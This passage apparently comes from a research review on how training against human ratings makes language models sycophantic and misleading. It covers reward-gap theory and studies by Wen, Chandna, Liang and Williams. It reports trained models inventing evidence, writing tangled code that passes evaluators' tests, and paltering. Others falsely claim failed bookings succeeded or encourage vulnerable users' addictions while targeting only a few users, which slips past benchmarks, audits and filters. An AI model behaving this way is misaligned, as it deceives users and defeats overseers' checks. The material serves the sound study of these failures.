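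where $U$ is again the share of base responses that score no higher than $y$. If every agreeing response scores even slightly above every correction, best-of-4 chooses an agreeing one unless all four drafts are corrections, which raises agreement from 30% to 76%. In KL-regularised training at $\beta = 2$, a lead of 0.05 would raise it only to 32%.

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta R_{\text{learned}}}$ is close to $1 + \beta R_{\text{learned}}$, so the change in agreement is roughly

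$$\beta\, p\,(1-p) \times (\text{average reward for agreement} - \text{average reward for correction})$$

Under weak optimisation, the direction of the change therefore depends only on which kind of response has the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap.

The gap in mean reward between agreement and correction may not predict the effect of stronger optimisation. Suppose corrections always earn 1, while agreeing responses usually earn 0 but 5% are persuasive enough to earn 3. Agreement earns 0.15 on average, so weak optimisation makes it less common. If 30% of the base model's responses agree, that share falls to 24% at $\beta = 1$ but rises to 55% at $\beta = 2$ and 90% at $\beta = 3$. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite reversal, in which a few outstanding corrections outweigh a higher average reward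 for agreement.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The mean reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction. Comparing two agreeing responses can't directly show which group raters prefer. For each mixed pair, let $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing response $y_1$ to the correction $y_0$. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias as the average log-odds of that choice:

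$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and developers have unlimited comparisons, $B$ equals the mean reward gap, because the log-odds of each choice then equal the difference between the two responses' scores. Weak optimisation increases sycophancy when $B$ is positive.

Balancing the training data between political viewpoints wouldn't remove this bias. Raters could favour agreement with the user whichever side of an issue the user takes, which would make $B$ positive for prompts from either side.

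$B$ can be negative even when raters choose agreement more than half the time, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses are subtly wrong and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are blatantly wrong and beat it only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the subtle responses and −4.60 for the blatant ones, so $B$ is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

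This exception offers little protection in practice. In the example, optimisation reduces agreement only until $\beta$ reaches about 0.1. Stronger optimisation removes blatant agreement but favours subtle agreement, which still scores above the corrections. The share of responses that agree, initially 30%, rises to 37% at $\beta = 1$ and about 75% at $\beta = 5$. The remaining agreement is also the kind raters find hardest to reject.

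Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues show that the mean reward gap is still at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the fitted formula's average error in predicting choices between mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, any $B$ above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. That corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 56% of the time in every mixed pair. A smaller $B$ guarantees nothing. In one of the paper's examples the errors are larger, and $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07.

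### Measuring the gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's tentative wrong answer or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under a hidden instruction to support the user and 64 under one to correct the user. They then scored the responses with public reward models of up to about 7 billion parameters.

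The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on 30 to 40% of them the agreeing responses had the higher average score. This share was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. It is large enough to affect many conversations with mistaken users.

The researchers then split the prompts by whether agreement had scored higher than correction, and applied best-of-n to responses from a different language model, without instructing it to agree or correct. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original across all the prompts.

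The prediction also held for responses the researchers hadn't scripted, so the gap wasn't just an artefact of the 128 scripted ones. But the same reward model measured the gap and picked the best response, so some agreement between the two was to be expected. The experiment also can't show where the gaps came from, because no human raters took part.

Some of the measured gap may reflect style, since an instruction to support the user can produce warmer or more confident writing, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Given what Singhal and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues found, this effect could be large. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

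### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out how large this has to be. Among all the models that are no more sycophantic than the base model, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would produce. There is exactly one, and developers can obtain it by training on

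$$R_{\text{learned}} - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example where training raised agreement from 30% to 54%, $m_1/m_0$ is $e$ and $\beta$ is 2, so the penalty is 0.5. Agreement then has a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as correction, and its share returns to 30%. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of different corrections, or of different agreeing responses, so training can still favour clear corrections over muddled ones.

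The guarantee is modest, since a model that starts with 30% agreement stays there. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy before reinforcement learning, so preventing an increase would not be enough. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose a single penalty that keeps average sycophancy from rising, though it can still rise on some prompts. They tested neither the per-prompt penalty nor the single one, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-n sampling less sycophantic.

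A more serious difficulty is detecting agreement. A detector may recognise "You're right" but miss a response that accepts the user's premise without saying so. Suppose that in the same example the detector catches only four fifths of the agreeing responses, so detected agreement makes up 24% of the base model's output and undetected agreement makes up 6%. With the penalty still at 0.5, training at $\beta = 5$ reduces detected agreement to 14% but raises undetected agreement to 44%. Developers relying on the detector would think they had reduced sycophancy, while the true rate had risen from 30% to 58%.

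The detector then makes errors of its own, and optimisation exploits them as it exploits the raters' errors, a risk that Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. Their penalty also applies only when the user's belief is false, so developers have to know which beliefs are false. That is easy for trivia questions with known answers but much harder for the contested or specialised claims on which raters are least reliable.

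### Who labels the answers

It may be better to change who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they hold the belief themselves. The second reason should matter most when people label answers to their own prompts, because someone with a misconception then also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic rewards and models than independent labelling, but they have not tested it.

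Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 30% of the time. If the person who wrote the prompt holds the misconception and also labels the answers, the agreeing answer is chosen 80% of the time. With independent raters, it is chosen 35% of the time if one in ten shares the misconception, but 60% if six in ten do. Independent labelling would therefore help least with the most common misconceptions, and it would not stop raters from choosing agreement because it seems kinder.

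The comparison of datasets by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives the conjecture some support. Chatbot Arena voters, who usually judge answers to their own prompts, had by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotator instructions, any of which could explain the contrast. A direct test would ask the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters to judge the same pairs of answers. The result would matter for any chatbot trained on its users' ratings, including GPT-4o, whose sycophancy after a 2025 update OpenAI attributed partly to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

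## Do models trained on ratings learn to mislead the raters?

When raters are biased, training can reward misleading answers, but that doesn't prove that models learn to produce them. Testing this requires questions with known answers, versions of a model from before and after training, and people who judge both versions without knowing which is which. Wen and colleagues ran this comparison with about 150 hours of human evaluation and found that training made wrong answers more convincing. Other researchers have since found serious problems with the study's training setup.

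### Intended and unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues use "sophistry" for output that convinces people it is right when it is wrong. Sophistry is intended when researchers use instructions, training data or rewards to steer a model towards misleading people. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), for example, trained a model to write vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Sophistry is unintended when developers want correct answers and use ordinary ratings and training methods, but the model learns to mislead people.

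Most earlier experiments studied intended sophistry, in which researchers deliberately make a model misleading, and assumed that the results would carry over to models that become misleading unintentionally. Sceptics could therefore argue that models mislead only when researchers build them to.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked one of the two and argued for it. An evaluator with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The programming task was the one described earlier, and evaluators had ten minutes for it.

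Both language models had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them with PPO using three different rewards:

- The task-specific reward for question answering came from a model that predicted people's verdicts on arguments of this kind. Those people had no time limit.
- The general reward for question answering came from a model trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
- The programming reward was the one described earlier, for passing the two simplest tests.

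The evaluators were probably more careful than typical raters. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had dropped people who were careless in a trial round or agreed with whatever the model argued, and they paid more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 for each question about a passage.

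### What changed after training

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three setups, but evaluators approved more outputs and made more mistakes. The false-positive rates below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
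| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The first two columns together show roughly how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. If accuracy stays the same, approving one more wrong output adds an error, and approving one more right output removes one. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, errors rose by much more than approval, so evaluators also approved fewer right answers than before, and their error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance.

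Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two question-answering setups and for nine of the ten programmers, so the increase did not come from just a few gullible evaluators. The programmers also kept up their effort, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness and tested them on 160 of the questions in each task. Accuracy rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. The original result was therefore due at least partly to the imperfect rewards, not to optimisation alone.

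### How the outputs misled people

The evaluators' reasons for their verdicts helped the researchers see what had gone wrong. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their fallacies subtler. In one case the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The model also quoted real phrases from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so evaluators could not always catch the error by checking a quotation against the text.

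The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first one. A program that passed those tests could still be far from correct. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the original model's error.

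The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small, named pieces of code that do one job each) and more tangled branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which these programs often passed. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

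### Why the probe may have failed

The probe that Wen and colleagues tested could not reliably detect these errors. It starts from two short exchanges in which a person asks whether the model is a helpful AI. The model answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the model's internal activity in the two cases gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity for a new output points in that direction. The researchers strengthened the method with a small neural network and searched over many settings.

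The original method had scored 99.3% on Hubinger and colleagues' model, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% means ranking every bad output above every good one. But it failed on the model trained with ordinary methods, so a detector's success on intended sophistry is weak evidence that it will work on the unintended kind. Later evidence about the training also supports the explanation suggested earlier, that the ordinarily trained model did not internally represent its programs as wrong.

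### The missing story

That evidence comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026). The researchers, who had planned to build on the experiment, reproduced its automatic results for question answering with the general reward, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model released with the original code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

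Chandna and colleagues read the code and found that neither reward model was given the story during training. Each received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, so it couldn't check the argument against the text. The language model did receive the story, but the code cut its input to a few hundred tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, it judged that about 86 to 88% did not.

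They then gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. Their appendix reports a rise from 36% to 70% instead, but the gain is large either way. They conclude that the original setup was closer to intended sophistry, because it left the model little to learn except how to sound convincing.

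The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would explain the poor readability without the model having learned to mislead. But they doubt that the cut-offs account for most of the programming result. The reward for passing two simple tests explains better than the token limit does why wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests.

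### How much the critique overturns

Chandna and colleagues retested one of the three setups and ran no human study. They argue that a model must exploit its reward model before it can mislead people, so preventing the exploitation should also prevent the misleading. This is plausible, but it doesn't change the original result, in which human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they had the full passage.

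One of their own experiments conflicts with their claim that the missing story and the cut-off text were entirely responsible for the pattern they call reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises and accuracy falls. In this ablation, an experiment that restores or removes part of a setup to see its effect, they kept the new model and prompts but took the full story away again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which confirms that the missing text mattered a great deal for learning the right answers, but reward hacking did not return. The new language model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it, and their experiments did not test the two separately. They reply that either explanation would show how fragile the original result was.

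The new prompts may have mattered more than their description as a minor change suggests. They told the language model that a fact checker would mark any quotation that did not match the story word for word, and told the reward model not to trust marked quotations. Invented quotations were among the original model's main tactics, and marking them gives a judge that has not read the story some information about it.

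The ablation also doesn't rule out evaluator hacking in the broader sense used here, which only requires approval to rise while accuracy stays level. This pattern was the original study's main finding with human evaluators. A model whose accuracy stays near 50% could still have become more persuasive, and no people judged its answers in the ablation.

### The original researchers' reply

The original researchers stand by their interpretation. They say they deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate flawed supervision, but did not instruct the model to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that using an exploitable reward doesn't make the result intended, since many reward models trained on human preferences can also be exploited. They also point out that the reward models and the human evaluators had different weaknesses, so success against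 one did not guarantee success against the other.

They left the story out of the reward model's input because real raters don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They say this setup is also realistic because common training software cuts off long inputs and many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They acknowledge that intention is a matter of degree and that others may set the threshold differently.

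The comparison with busy raters is reasonable but limited, because a busy rater can look up a suspicious claim and the reward model could not. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier research that this design drew on had other help, such as verified quotations or an opponent arguing for the other answer. Hiding most of the story from the language model is harder to justify, because a developer who noticed that a model couldn't read the text it was answering questions about would normally fix the problem.

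The reply also fits poorly with the original paper, which described its training as "standard" and contrasted it with earlier work that used rewards designed to be hacked. The critics' claim that the paper never mentioned the missing information is a little too strong, because a table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the story. But the table also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it, so readers could easily have taken the entries as shorthand.

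The original experiment is therefore good evidence that optimising a model against a poorly informed judge can produce arguments that mislead better-informed people. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary preference training does this, or how large the effect usually is.

### When persuasion is easier to learn than accuracy

The dispute suggests when training is likely to favour persuasion. A model that becomes more accurate gains approval of roughly

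$$(\text{rise in accuracy}) \times (\text{approval rate for right answers} - \text{approval rate for wrong answers})$$

provided that its style stays the same. Suppose a model can find the right answer in the 12% of cases where the shortened story contains it, and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy can't exceed 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%, which is only 6 points better than guessing throughout. If the judge approves right answers 20 points more often than wrong ones, those 6 points of accuracy earn 1.2 points of approval. A model that reads the whole story and reaches 72% earns 4.4. With a judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, neither earns anything.

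A more convincing style, however, can raise approval on every question, whether or not the model knows the answer. In the original question-answering setup, the model had little room to become more accurate and the judge had little means of recognising accuracy, so the model was likely to learn persuasion. The figures are illustrative, and some improvement was possible, since accuracy rose in the control experiment, which rewarded correctness itself and presumably used the same shortened stories.

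Developers can restore missing text, but some questions are beyond both the model and its raters even with the full text. A question about an unsettled scientific result could be one example. Better models leave fewer such questions in any fixed set of tasks, but people also tend to give better models harder work.

### When the assistant has the facts

Persuasion can also raise ratings when the model has the facts and the rater doesn't. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied this case with a simulated shop, where an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant also has some or all of the product details. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or left this unknown.

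The table compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after training aimed at immediate user satisfaction. It shows how often each version said that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so these figures also show how much a customer could learn from the assistant's recommendation. When the assistant said that a product had the feature, its information supported the claim 73% of the time before training and 39% after. Yet satisfaction rose, and more than 80% of responses received the highest rating.

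Having the facts made the assistant only somewhat more truthful. False claims rose by 56 points when it had the information that the feature was missing, compared with a 64-point rise in unsupported claims when it lacked that information. This failure can therefore occur even when the model has the relevant information, as long as the rater can't check the claim.

Liang and colleagues take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth. They measure this indifference by comparing what a model claims with what it seems to believe:

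$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model claims a statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false, $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the statement in a multiple-choice question, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 if the model's claims closely follow its beliefs and near 1 if they are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

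Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, not confused about them. If so, comparing a model's claims with its answers to direct questions could expose some cases that the probe in the programming experiment would miss. But answers to multiple-choice questions are only an indirect measure of what a model believes, and further training could change them too.

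The most damaging tactic was paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering was associated with worse purchases, and the associated loss nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale of how well the purchase served the customer. The loss associated with claims made without evidence stayed roughly the same, at 0.58 before training and 0.53 after. These figures come from a regression, so they don't prove that paltering caused the worse choices. They do suggest that checking each sentence for factual errors would miss some of the most harmful answers.

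The size of the effect in the shop experiment is a poor guide to ordinary conversations. The shop scenarios put honesty in conflict with satisfaction, since customers are disappointed to learn that the cheapest product lacks the right feature. On two broader sets of prompts, the misleading tactics became only about 4 to 10% more frequent, compared with 27 to 58% in the shop. A language model identified the tactics, matching the majority view of human judges 70 to 90% of the time, but those judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Training on simulated users, which is common in such research, adds further uncertainty.

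### Recent studies with human evaluators

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong answers, even when the model isn't trained further on their ratings. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) randomly assigned participants to see different kinds of explanation, with 25 people in each group and an incentive to judge correctly. The AI's answers were right half the time. People accepted more of the AI's answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written after the answer.

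The study measures "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept. If people accept 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are right, the false-positive rate is 70% but false trust is 50%. False trust was lowest when people saw the case for and against an answer, so showing evaluators both may help them. But the study did not compare models before and after training on ratings, so it can't show whether that training makes explanations more misleading.

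*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) also used questions with known answers. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems, some with justifications and some without. The aim was to find which language models could stand in for human raters, so the study doesn't settle the dispute about training either.

A direct test would repeat the original comparison with both models given the full story, and ask people to judge the answers. It could then withhold the story from the reward model alone, the language model alone, and both. If false-positive rates rose only when the reward model lacked the story, that lack would be the main cause. If they also rose when the reward model had the full story, missing text could not fully explain the increase.

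## Training on users' feedback, and influence over the people who give it

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. Developers can also collect ratings from a chatbot's own users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside a reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this feedback appeals to developers because it is free, optimising for it can increase use of the product, and it helps a model adapt to each person.

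Users know better than any paid rater what they meant by a question. But they often ask about their own lives, so they have a stake in hearing that they are right. They also tend to rate an answer before seeing the results of acting on it. And the model may have a lot of information about a user, from the conversation or from stored notes on earlier ones, whereas it usually has none about a paid rater. A trick for winning a user's approval can therefore be tailored to that person, instead of having to work on raters in general.

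A conversation can also change the person who rates it. Suppose a booking assistant falsely tells a traveller that their flight is booked, and the traveller presses thumbs up. The assistant has fooled them about one output, but they still want a flight and would take the rating back if they learned the truth. Now suppose an assistant convinces a cautious saver that gambling would provide the excitement their life lacks. The saver may know everything relevant about the assistant's advice and still rate it highly, because the conversation has changed what they want.

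One way to tell these cases apart is to show people everything that happened and ask them for a new rating. A rating won by a lie should fall, and one won by cheering someone up may fall the next day, once the mood has passed. But a rating won by changing someone's preferences may stay high, and it is then unclear whether the original rating was a mistake.

### When what the user wants can change

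Comparing $R_{\text{human}}$ with $R^*$ is simplest if what people want stays the same during optimisation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when it doesn't. In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later request, and even less clear if the assistant caused her to change her mind. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly and feel content, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

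To describe such cases, write $\theta$ for everything in a person's state of mind that affects their judgements, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Let $R_\theta(t)$ be the reward that a person in state $\theta$ would give to what the system does at step $t$. The person starts in state $\theta_0$, is in state $\theta_t$ at step $t$ and ends in state $\theta_H$. A system could then maximise any of these totals:

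$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t) \qquad\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t) \qquad\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$$

Three totals measure how good the whole interaction is according to the person as they are at the start, at each moment and at the end. If $\theta$ never changes, the three totals are the same.

Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob to show how a person's judgements at different times can favour different actions. A system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates further exposure at +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. If the system scores each exposure by his judgement at the time, two exposures add up to 0 and three to +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. If it uses his final judgement, even one exposure is worthwhile, because the believer approves of it in retrospect.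 If it uses his initial judgement, it should leave him alone.

The starting judgement isn't always safer. If Bob were a believer to begin with, a system that maximised his starting judgement would keep exposing him, and would convert him again if he lost interest. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

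Developers implicitly choose between these totals when they choose a training method, and so decide whose judgement counts, even if they never think about changing preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems trained on clicks to the moment-by-moment total, because each click reflects the user's state at the time. They compare ordinary preference training of language models to the final total, because people judge a response after reading it. Training against a fixed reward model can resemble the initial total, though all three correspondences are loose.

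The mathematics doesn't determine which choice is right. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Bob's situation is ambiguous in this sense, and most people would side with the original Bob. But if the numbers described piano lessons that a child dreads at first and later loves, many people would side with the child's later self, although the formal problem would be identical.

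A natural response is to stop the system from planning far ahead, so that it can't gain from changing people slowly. This rules out some kinds of influence, but others work immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users trust the recommendations less later, so only a system that plans further ahead has reason to avoid it. But planning further ahead can also lead a system to change people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases where a person's mind can change in only one way, and irreversibly. A system that maximises the sum of the person's ratings at each moment will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person gives higher ratings in the long run.

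They also propose a cautious standard, which permits a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system at all:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t R_\theta(t)\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{none}}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(t)\right] \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

This allows a tutor or a therapist to change people in ways that all their possible selves would welcome. In Bob's case it allows only inaction, since the original Bob objects to every exposure. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one either could lead to unwanted influence or might be too cautious to be useful. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

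The test for evaluator hacking is whether approval rose while true quality stayed level or fell. When a person's preferences have really changed, the result therefore depends on whether quality is defined by their old preferences or their new ones. This problem doesn't arise in every case, since the traveller with no flight has been misled by any standard.

### Training on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down

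Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns when its users reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the model responded to a new sample of these situations while a second language model played the user and rated the responses from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.

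They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and so doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. They repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations covered four kinds of use:

- Therapy talk: users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use or theft, and gave high ratings to responses that supported it. The model learned to encourage them. It told a pharmacist who was thinking of stealing medication to pay for gambling that her plan was "clever".
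- Booking assistance: the booking tool always failed, and users could not see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, or to talk users out of booking.
- Action advice: users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.
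- Political questions: the model inferred users' views from their questions and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training. Three Gemma 2 models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

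The booking lies fooled the user about an unseen action, a problem that Lang and colleagues analysed in theory. In therapy talk and political questions, the model mostly told users what they already wanted to hear. It gained by changing the user only in action advice, where persuading someone to smoke led to a happier user and a higher rating. The conversations in these four settings had only one or two turns, and exploratory training over up to ten steps was too unstable to make the model significantly more harmful. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about lasting changes in preferences. Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence.

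### Targeting two users in a hundred

Most people seeking help with an addiction would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into a vulnerable group, who rewarded encouragement of the addiction, and a larger group, who rewarded sound advice. The model also received notes on each user, which described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

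Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The exact solution to KL-regularised training suggests why such a small group can matter. It reweights the possible answers to each prompt separately, so the share of users who send that prompt doesn't appear in the formula. KTO is a different method, but the same reasoning probably applies to it. If the model can recognise a vulnerable user, good feedback from everyone else does little to discourage it from exploiting that user.

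The proportion of users who are vulnerable matters more when the model can't reliably distinguish them from other users. If encouragement gains $g$ rating points from a vulnerable user and loses $l$ from anyone else, it raises the expected rating whenever the probability that the user is vulnerable exceeds $l/(g+l)$. With a gain of 6 and a loss of 2, that threshold is 25%.

In one follow-up experiment, half the users were vulnerable, but both groups began their conversations identically, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. In another experiment, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to exploit this clue faster than descriptions of gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest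 that calling a user gullible may have made the model more careful at first.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect. If a model harms only 2% of its users and an auditor reads 50 conversations at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them involves a vulnerable user. The model that targeted 2% of users also scored the same as the original model on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and many of the models trained entirely on vulnerable users showed little change.

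Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it responded. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes described manipulating people for their own benefit. This resembles a deliberate strategy, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. The researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent.

### Safety data and filters

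One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples of safe and unsafe behaviour from public datasets into the training data. This reduced the harm in therapy conversations only slightly, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The other was to have GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

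In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this, although it could see the failed tool call and its instructions described hiding errors as deception. The filter had therefore become a second evaluator with its own weaknesses, and training favoured behaviour that got past both the users and the filter. This behaviour may be partly an artefact of the setup, because the tool's error message included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error.

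In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Removing the worst examples is therefore not enough if the rest still reward milder forms of the same behaviour.

### What simulated users can show

The researchers chose how the simulated users would respond, so the experiments show what training does if some people reward harmful advice, but not how many real people do. Williams and colleagues say they set out to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and did not try to estimate how often it does.

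Some of the settings were also less realistic than others. A real booking tool works most of the time, and Williams and colleagues call their action advice setup unrealistic because harmful choices led to good experiences. Every simulated conversation received a rating, but most real users never press either button, and a person in distress may just leave. If vulnerable users rarely gave feedback, there would be less of it to train on. But a large company has far more conversations than this experiment used, so even rare feedback could add up.

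Testing this on real users would be expensive and, for topics such as addiction, ethically difficult. Williams and colleagues therefore cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence, but problems with its training setup make that support weaker than it seemed in 2024. Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This pattern is suggestive, but companion chatbots may also attract more vulnerable users, and nobody has shown that the training caused those conversations.

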